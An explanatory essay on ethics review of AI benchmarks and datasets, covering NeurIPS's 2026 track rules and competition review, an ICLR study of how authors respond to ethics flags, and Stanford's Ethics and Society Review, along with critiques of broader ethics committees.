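NeurIPS renamed its benchmark track "Evaluations & Datasets" for 2026. *Introducing the Evaluations & Datasets Track at NeurIPS 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026) explains that researchers often disagree because they evaluate systems differently, so evaluation deserves study in its own right. The track's call for papers requires authors to state what claims their work supports, under what assumptions, and with what limitations.

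The two chemists with their 1,000 school questions could meet this rule in a paragraph. They would say that the score measures how well a model answers multiple-choice questions on school chemistry, that they assume the model did not see the questions in training, and that the score is not evidence that the model can teach. The school district that bought the model as a tutor would at least have had a warning. The rule deals with validity, and conference reviewers can enforce it without deciding which tasks matter most. Critics of benchmarks have proposed adding that judgement to ethics review.

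Authors of new datasets have a further duty. They already had to supply a file in a format called Croissant, which lets software read a description of the data. They must now add what NeurIPS calls responsible-AI metadata. The hosting guidelines from NeurIPS list the fields:

| Field | What the authors must describe |
|---|---|
| Limitations | Gaps in the data, and uses they advise against |
| Biases | Groups or situations that the data over- or under-represent |
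| Sensitive information | Details such as age, health, politics or religion |
| Use cases | What the data are meant to measure, and the evidence that they do |
| Social impact | Possible good and bad effects, misuse, and any safeguards |
| Origin | Source datasets, any synthetic data, and who collected and labelled the data, and how |

Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that the rule is meant to reduce misuse, biased results and misleading conclusions. The metadata file has an advantage over an impact statement because it stays with the data, and people who download a dataset from a hosting site may never open the paper. Filling in the fields can also make creators examine their data, which might have led NIST to notice the children in Special Database 18.

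Software checks whether the fields are present, and reviewers judge the quality of their contents. Missing fields may be grounds for rejection. In its reviewing guidelines for the track, NeurIPS tells reviewers to report empty or placeholder text, and the chairs may reject a paper for it without full review. This rule is stricter than the checklist. A bland but complete answer will still pass if the reviewer is in a hurry.

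The same guidelines tell reviewers to flag a paper only if it seems to raise an ethical issue that they aren't confident they can assess or suggest a remedy for. One example is a dataset for testing child-safety filters that seems to lack proper access controls, when the reviewer doesn't know how specialists handle such material. A benchmark of news articles, some of them racist or misogynist, needs no flag if the reviewer can identify the problem and suggest a solution. This is a good use of scarce experts, but it means the number of flags reflects reviewers' uncertainty, so a fall in the number could mean that reviewers have learned to deal with problems themselves.

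According to a NeurIPS (2026) FAQ, the metadata rule does not apply to a submission that introduces no new data, such as a benchmark consisting only of an environment. An environment is the setting in which an AI system acts, like a copy of a shopping website. Researchers who submit an agent test may therefore never have to fill in the social impact field, although agents can harm strangers during the test. The researchers must still complete the checklist, and a reviewer can still flag the paper.

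The track's preference for openness also works badly for benchmarks of dangerous knowledge. NeurIPS allows restricted access only where it serves the public good, as with sensitive medical records, and the procedure for getting access must be open to a large section of the public. Authors may keep some test data private if the public part is the paper's main contribution. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has public questions and a smaller private set, would fit these rules. The Virology Capabilities Test would not, because its creators, for good reason, keep all the questions from the public. More dangerous benchmarks therefore have to find reviewers elsewhere.

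NeurIPS also requires a statement of funding and competing interests in the final version of every accepted paper. This rule would have required Epoch AI to disclose OpenAI's funding in a NeurIPS paper on FrontierMath, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems would have learned of the funding too late to refuse to contribute.

### Competitions

NeurIPS reviews competitions before they take place. Its 2026 call for competitions set deadlines of 15 May for proposals and 15 June for decisions. It recommended that organisers start their competitions in June and finish by the end of October, and winners and organisers are due to present the results on 11 and 12 December. The objection that review comes after the work is done is much weaker here, because organisers can still change the task, the data or the rules.

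The 2025 NeurIPS call has one sentence, under scientific relevance, on ethical considerations, including the risks of the task and the dataset. The 2026 call repeats the sentence in the same place. It also encourages proposals on evaluating AI agents, which the 2025 call does not mention, but does not address the particular risks of agents.

Reviewers of the 2026 proposals have more guidance on ethics than reviewers had in 2025. The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines for the competition track make "Ethics and risk" one of five criteria, alongside the scientific question, the data, the evaluation and the organisation. Reviewers must ask whether the organisers have identified and reduced problems of privacy, consent, bias, misuse and harm. If AI agents take part, reviewers must consider "risks from agent actions", which also appear in a list of common concerns. Reviewers of 2025 proposals could have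 asked about agents too, but were not prompted to.

NeurIPS does not define these risks, give examples, or tell reviewers to ask whether an agent can reach outsiders. Organisers may also have had little time to prepare an answer. The newsletter that publicised the guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) links to a post dated 12 May, three days before proposals were due, though the guidelines may have been online earlier.

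If a competition has a humanitarian purpose, reviewers must also ask whether the affected community is meaningfully involved. NeurIPS wants to avoid "parachute science", in which outside researchers study a community's problems without giving its members a real part in the work. The 2025 call already discouraged this. Reviewers don't have to ask the same question about other competitions, although the people affected may have just as much at stake. For example, the GermEval organisers released young people's test answers, but nobody would have had to consult those young people under this rule because the competition had no humanitarian purpose.

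Reviewers would, however, have had to consider misuse before the GermEval organisers published anything. NeurIPS does not hide the names on competition proposals, so reviewers would also have known who the organisers were and could have asked about David Scheffer's part in developing the picture tests. They might still have accepted the competition, because reviewers give a proposal one overall score from 1 to 6, with no minimum for ethics, and a strong scientific case can outweigh a weak answer on harm. The call describes the committee as experts in machine learning and in organising competitions, and doesn't mention ethics reviewers.

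### What authors change after a flag

NeurIPS doesn't publish most of its rejected papers, so the best evidence on how authors respond to ethical criticism comes from ICLR, which publishes every submission with its reviews. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 flagged ICLR submissions between 2022 and 2026. The yearly number rose from 107 to 1,100, partly because the conference grew. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later public versions of these papers and confirmed 446 by reading each one alongside the original submission.

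They then compared the flagged part of each paper. In 217 cases the authors changed nothing relevant. In another 153 they mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a paragraph on limitations. The authors changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases, or 17 per cent. Some of these authors removed identifying details from their data, restricted access, or obtained consent or committee review.

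Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three accepted. One called peer review "an editorial process", and another compared it to a coin flip.

Many of the 83 per cent who changed nothing or only the wording probably had nothing to fix. Nishi and colleagues did not judge whether each flag was justified. If a third of the flags were groundless, as the NeurIPS figures for 2021 suggest, and all 76 changes were responses to justified flags, then about a quarter of the authors with a real problem changed their methods or procedures, which is still a poor result. But the study leaves out projects that authors abandoned after a flag, and it doesn't cover accepted papers, where the organisers can insist on changes before publication.

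NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to seek out previous reviews, because doing so could reveal who the authors are, so an ethics flag is usually lost when a paper is rejected. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, and that an independent ethics reviewer then look at the concern afresh. Disclosure would solve the problem with little extra work and give authors a reason to deal with a justified concern the first time.

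Their other main proposal is an early ethics submission, while researchers can still change their data collection and experiments. Requiring this for more than 13,000 papers would be a great burden, and most of their authors would have nothing to report. Requiring it only for new datasets about people and for tests of agents that can reach outsiders would be more manageable. NeurIPS already reviews competitions at that stage, and Stanford University has tried ethics review at the funding stage.

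### Publishing elsewhere

Researchers who dislike the ethics questions can avoid them by not submitting to NeurIPS. Even those who do submit may post their paper online before review, so a benchmark can attract users before reviewers have seen it. Rejection denies the benchmark the conference's endorsement but does not remove the dataset. Companies depend on conferences even less, since they can announce a benchmark on their own websites and their researchers may have no academic careers to protect.

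Srikumar and colleagues note a concern that company laboratories, which produce a growing share of the most cited papers, are not open about how they review their own research. The organisers' best reply is that other institutions have followed their example. Luccioni and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had set up reviews of their own and cited NeurIPS as an impetus. Microsoft's research division had been running a review programme since 2013, so the claim can be true of Microsoft only if it refers to something newer.

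NeurIPS has stronger penalties for researchers who break the code. It can withdraw their published papers, bar them from future conferences, and report them to their institutions. Being reported may have serious consequences for a university researcher, but it probably matters less to employees of a company that commissioned the benchmark, because the company already knows what they did.

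## Stanford's Ethics and Society Review: a condition of funding

Since 2020, researchers who want a grant from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) have had to go through the university's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which asks about harm to society, before they receive the money. By the time a conference reviews a benchmark, its creators have usually spent their money and collected their data.

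The idea for the review came out of a failed grant application. In Stanford's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls an email in which a fellow applicant, the philosopher Debra Satz, remarked that ethics committees look at risks to human subjects but not to human society. Bernstein, Satz and their colleagues tied the review to grants because most AI research at Stanford never goes before an ethics committee, while researchers often seek funding.

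### How the scheme works

Applicants submit a statement of about one page with their proposal. The instructions, Stanford's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, suggest that they first describe a risk that could arise once the research leaves the laboratory, such as someone using an algorithm to discriminate against low-income students. Applicants then name a principle that anyone in their field should follow to reduce the risk, and explain how their own project will follow it. Bernstein and colleagues added the requirement to propose remedies because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

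HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals and forwards only those it wants to fund to the ESR panel. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from a different discipline. The first panel included anthropologists, historians, philosophers, computer scientists and medical researchers. Panellists write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, but applicants never see the score. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decide which applicants must reply. The other applicants receive the comments and can go ahead.

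The exchange between the panel and applicants can run to several rounds. According to Stanford's *Ethics & Society Review*, it takes one to two weeks, and the applicants' replies, including any promises, become part of their statement. The chairs handle the correspondence after the first round so that anonymous panellists don't have to argue with their own colleagues. The panel then recommends for or against funding, and HAI makes the final decision. Unlike an ethics committee, the panel can't veto a project, but applicants don't receive the money until the process is over.

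### What the panel asked for

One large proposal was for AI tutors online and in schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, whose data they would learn from, and whether a system rewarded for keeping pupils engaged would concentrate on the pupils most likely to stay anyway. The team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the tutors with diverse groups, and consult experts on educational equity. The question about engagement concerned what to measure, which is also the main question to ask about a benchmark.

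Another team wanted to detect stress in people at work. The researchers foresaw that employers or repressive governments might misuse the technology, but offered no plan to address this. After the panel sent the proposal back, they explained how they would protect their own data and promised to discuss privacy in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, though the promise required little of the researchers and would not stop an employer from buying the technology.

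Stanford HAI (2024) describes the best case, a later project to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. Its researchers realised that others could use the tool to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel encouraged them to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and found the existing guidance inadequate. They then returned to the panel voluntarily, and the ESR began to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

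### The first-year study

In its first year the panel read 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants (small grants for early-stage work). Bernstein and colleagues report that the panel sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, three of them more than once. It eventually recommended all 41.

They also counted the issues in the 35 seed proposals. The panel's column covers only issues that the applicants had not already raised.

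| Issue | Raised by applicants | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal representation in the data or among users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an ethics committee, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving the people affected in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Research methods | 1 | 2 |

The panel found something new in 26 of the 35 proposals, but suggested a way to reduce a risk in only six. The last row matters most for benchmarks, since their most common fault is a lack of construct validity. Bernstein and colleagues mostly leave methods to the scientific reviewers, although panellists disagreed about this. Sociologists often regard bad methods as an ethical problem because wrong conclusions can lead to bad public policy.

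Researchers from 23 of the seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, though more than a third of those who had passed at the first attempt would do so only if they had to. Fifty-eight per cent, or 15 of the 26 respondents shown in the charts, agreed that the process had influenced the design of their project, though five of them only "somewhat" agreed. Four of the six researchers who had to reply to the panel agreed (67 per cent), as did 11 of the other 20. These groups are too small to show whether the extra rounds made a difference.

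Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change they had made, and two of these described significant changes. One engineering team was thinking of making privacy its main research question. Six expected the review to shape their projects, but it was too early to say how. Five saw no effect, and the last could have made changes but had already collected the data.

All of this evidence is self-reported by researchers, and there was no comparison group. Bernstein and colleagues also didn't know what the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and a few had applied partly because of the review. The scheme's designers ran the evaluation, but brought in outsiders for the interviews. Nobody surveyed the holders of the large grants, whose proposals had all gone back for discussion.

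A better test would compare the original proposals with the resulting papers, much as Nishi and colleagues did with flagged ICLR submissions. They found that 17 per cent of the authors had changed their methods or procedures. A quarter of Stanford's interviewees named a change, but they were recalling their plans, so the two figures don't show that early review works better than late review.

### From pilot to routine

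By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers, according to a letter from Stanford HAI to the National Science Foundation. The most common risks were bias (80 per cent of projects), deliberate misuse (61 per cent) and worsening inequality (60 per cent). The letter contains no new figures on how many researchers changed their plans, which would be the most useful information for other funders.

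Applicants to the foundation already describe how their work might benefit society, and the letter's signatories proposed that the foundation also ask how it might do harm. They acknowledged that this takes time and expertise, and thought adding one or two people to an existing panel might be easier than creating a separate one.

The scheme is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due on 18 August 2026, offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and requires a one-page ESR statement. It also lists the panel's recommendation as one of seven selection criteria. In the first year, the panel saw proposals only after HAI had picked them on merit, and its job was to improve them. If its recommendation now affects which proposals HAI picks, the panel is judging applicants as well as helping them improve their proposals. An engineer interviewed in the first year feared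 that scientific merit and "societal good" would be combined into one score. The call doesn't specify how much weight the recommendation has.

### A hypothetical benchmark

Suppose two Stanford researchers ask HAI for $70,000 to build a benchmark of how well language models mark school essays. They plan to collect 4,000 essays by 15-year-olds from three school districts, remove the names, and score each model by how often its mark matches the teacher's.

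In their statement, the researchers write that a school district may read that a model agrees with teachers 90 per cent of the time and let it mark exams alone. Their principle is that a marking benchmark should show how a model treats different pupils, so they will report separate scores for pupils who speak another language at home.

HAI likes the proposal, and a computer scientist and a sociologist read it for the panel. The sociologist asks why agreement with teachers is the right target, since some teachers may mark pupils down for a foreign-sounding name. The computer scientist asks what stops companies from training their models on the published essays. Both are fairly concerned, so the panel wants answers to both questions.

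The researchers reply that a second teacher, who sees neither the name nor the first mark, will mark every essay. They will also keep one district's essays private. The panel then asks what they will do if the models mark one group much more harshly, and they promise to report the gap next to the overall score. The panel recommends the project, HAI releases the money, and the team starts collecting essays. If the panel had raised these points after publication, the team would have had to mark 4,000 essays again and throw out every score that other research groups had reported.

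The pupils' privacy could still go unexamined in both reviews. Stanford tells applicants to leave risks to participants, including data privacy, to the ethics committee. But the committee may decide that essays without names involve no human subjects, and then nobody has to ask about the pupil who wrote about a parent's arrest. A panellist might raise the issue anyway, as panellists raised similar ones in six of the first-year proposals.

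It is also unclear who would check that the researchers kept their promises. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for yearly updates, but the 2026 call requires only a final report on findings, impact and future plans. If HAI turned the proposal down on merit, the team could build the benchmark with other funding and no review. Many benchmarks don't need a grant, and the two chemists could write their 1,000 questions in a few weekends.

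### Other designs

Microsoft's programme covers researchers who never apply for a grant. It advises and reviews the company's own teams when they do academic research with people or people's data. Its review board has been registered with the federal government since 2017, according to Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB*. In Research Ethics Reimagined's *Research and AI With Mary L. Gray*, the anthropologist who chairs the programme recalls that one practical motive was that some researchers needed a review to publish. Journals and conferences had thus given Microsoft a reason to review this research, although the Common Rule did not require it to.

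A benchmark of chemistry questions would probably fall outside a programme about people and their data. Microsoft Research's *Dataset Reflection Questions* (2025) comes closer to covering one. Researchers use it to think about the possible effects of using a dataset and to decide how to run the study or describe its limitations, but nobody has to approve their answers.

The European Union reviews the ethics of every proposal it considers for funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals* describes the procedure in the EU's 2014–2020 research programme. Applicants filled in a checklist and wrote more only if they declared an issue. Two or more independent experts then screened the proposal, and serious or complex cases went on to a fuller assessment. For the European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research, staff first separated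 out the proposals that raised no immediate issue. The checklist in the current programme has a section on AI that covers possible harm to society, among other issues, so a European benchmark team would have to answer these questions even if it used no personal data.

The European Research Council's ethics review takes place at a similar stage to Stanford's but has more force. In complex cases, researchers' promises become part of the grant contract, according to *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025). Its weakness is that it starts with the applicants' own list of issues, so researchers who see no problem in their benchmark will report none.

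The Ada Lovelace Institute would rather improve the committees that already exist. In a 2022 study, it recommended that they ask AI researchers for statements about effects on society, review risky projects at several stages instead of once, and recruit members from more disciplines and people with direct experience of the problems. Review at several stages would suit benchmarks, which people keep using and changing for years. But the institute also found that committee members are often unpaid and lack training in AI, so its plan depends on the extra money it asked for.

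In a 2019 essay in the magazine *Aeon*, the philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel proposed committees, modelled on those for animal research, to review work that might create conscious AI systems and to protect the systems themselves. Members would include AI designers, consciousness researchers, ethicists and interested members of the public. Basl and Schwitzgebel expected such committees to approve all the AI research of the time, and wanted them in place before that changed. If a system could suffer, a benchmark might repeat the cause of its suffering thousands of times. Members of animal research committees agree that a mouse feels pain, but consciousness researchers don't agree on how to tell whether a machine does.

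### The case against wider committees

Social scientists have complained about ethics committees for decades, mostly because the committees review conversations as if they were drug trials. *The case against ethics review in the social sciences* (Schrag, 2011) collects examples. One committee wanted written consent from about 250 employees of a games company, every delivery person, and the waitresses who brought the researcher pizza. Another blocked interviews with imprisoned failed suicide bombers, partly because it believed that prisoners can't freely consent. Anyone who wants committees to consider effects on society as well has to explain why the committees would judge those effects more sensibly.

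Schrag also argues that governments imposed review on medicine after documented abuses, then extended it to social science without finding a comparable record there. Benchmarks have a mixed record. NIST gave away mugshots of children, and researchers kept using face datasets after their owners withdrew them, but nobody has documented anything similar for multiple-choice math questions. Schrag's argument is therefore a good reason not to review every benchmark, but it is much weaker against reviewing those built from people's pictures or writing.

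Stanford's reviewers accept much of this criticism. Waeiss and colleagues oppose a wider remit for American ethics committees because the committees are overworked and poorly trained, and because researchers may leave ethical judgment to them. They prefer coaching by colleagues, but it is hard to coach people while controlling their funding. Bernstein and colleagues admit that panellists tend to act as reviewers, and that at least one wanted to veto several projects. One applicant felt that the last round of questions was "a little bit like busy work."

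The most visible drawback of ethics review is delay. *Rethinking Ethics Review for International Relations Research* (Shesterinina, Dionigi and colleagues, 2025) reports that slow reviews kept Western European universities from collecting data with a Ukrainian research team during the first weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion, though the Ukrainian team had started immediately. In a Canadian survey described in University Affairs' *Beyond protection?*, 58 per cent of 620 social scientists said ethics review had deterred them from doing research. The surveyors had contacted 4,625 people, and those with a grievance were probably the most likely to respond.

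Stanford's exchange of one or two weeks is short by comparison, and it takes place while applicants are already waiting for a grant decision. But the process would be difficult to scale. David Magnus, one of the founders, has said that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be very different from reviewing 40. In the first year, about 15 panellists reviewed 41 proposals. Each proposal had two readers, so each panellist read five or six. At that rate, 4,000 proposals would need nearly 1,500 panellists. Bernstein and colleagues think staff could first filter out about half of the proposals, as European Research Council staff do, but the rest would still need more than 700 panellists.

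Committees also judge risks badly. According to Schrag, they often assume that questions about past trauma will harm people, despite research showing that victims benefit from the chance to talk. When a researcher sent the same proposal to the chairs of 18 committees, their responses varied widely. Nobody has tested the Stanford panel in this way. Bernstein and colleagues expect different panellists to show similar levels of concern, but call for a study of whether they would raise the same problems.

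The review's cases suggest that a panel can be useful without being good at forecasting. One panellist asked how a project on rising seas would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The researcher explained that sea level doesn't necessarily rise more near an ice sheet, and the panel dropped the question. Correcting this mistake took one email, whereas a mistaken veto would have stopped the project.

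Rebecca Tapscott, a political scientist, objects that more expertise would not solve the problem. In medicine, people largely agree that death and pain are bad. Tapscott argues in *"Beneficence" and Its Discontents* (2025) that social scientists have no such shared account, because part of their work is to dispute what counts as harm or benefit. After examining the arguments over four controversies, Tapscott concludes that committees' decisions reflect the views of whoever sits on them. Such review may still be worth having, but a committee's approval shouldn't certify that the research is ethical.

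This criticism applies fully to a benchmark like the essay-marking one. One panellist may think that machine marking frees teachers to teach, and another that it degrades their profession, and no evidence will settle which of them should decide. Bernstein and colleagues reply that their panel consists of respected academics from across the university. That reply is weak, because respected academics also have political views, and the panel has had no members from the communities that the research might affect.

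A better answer is that a funder has to make such judgements anyway. HAI's first selection criterion in 2026 is the likelihood of a positive impact, and judging that is no less political than judging the likelihood of a negative one. Rejected applicants can look for money elsewhere, but that defence would fail if every funder used the same panel, a possibility that Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss academic freedom. Twenty of the 26 researchers in their survey wanted the panel to be able to reject proposals, but several interviewees thought it should do so only after other efforts had failed.

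Supporters of wider review can also cite practice in other countries. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024), an article in *Science*, reports that many countries consider the long-term implications of research for society. In Spain, a royal decree requires evaluation of psychosocial issues in clinical trials. Waeiss and colleagues write that only the United States forbids its committees to consider downstream consequences. Evidently committees elsewhere can ask about them without stopping research. But the Spanish rule concerns medicine, where Tapscott thinks people agree most about harm, so it is weak evidence of how a committee would handle essay marking.

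None of these panels has authority over a company that funds its own research. Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022) make this point in *Broadening the Ethical Scope* about medical AI, most of which is privately funded. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could make review a condition of something their researchers want, such as interns or new staff. They think this would help companies avoid scandals and prepare for regulation. Microsoft has shown that this is possible, though a company's panel answers to the company.

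Private funding can also work against openness, as it did when OpenAI secretly funded FrontierMath. How well a condition of funding works depends on the funder, and OpenAI had no reason to require a question about its own secrecy.
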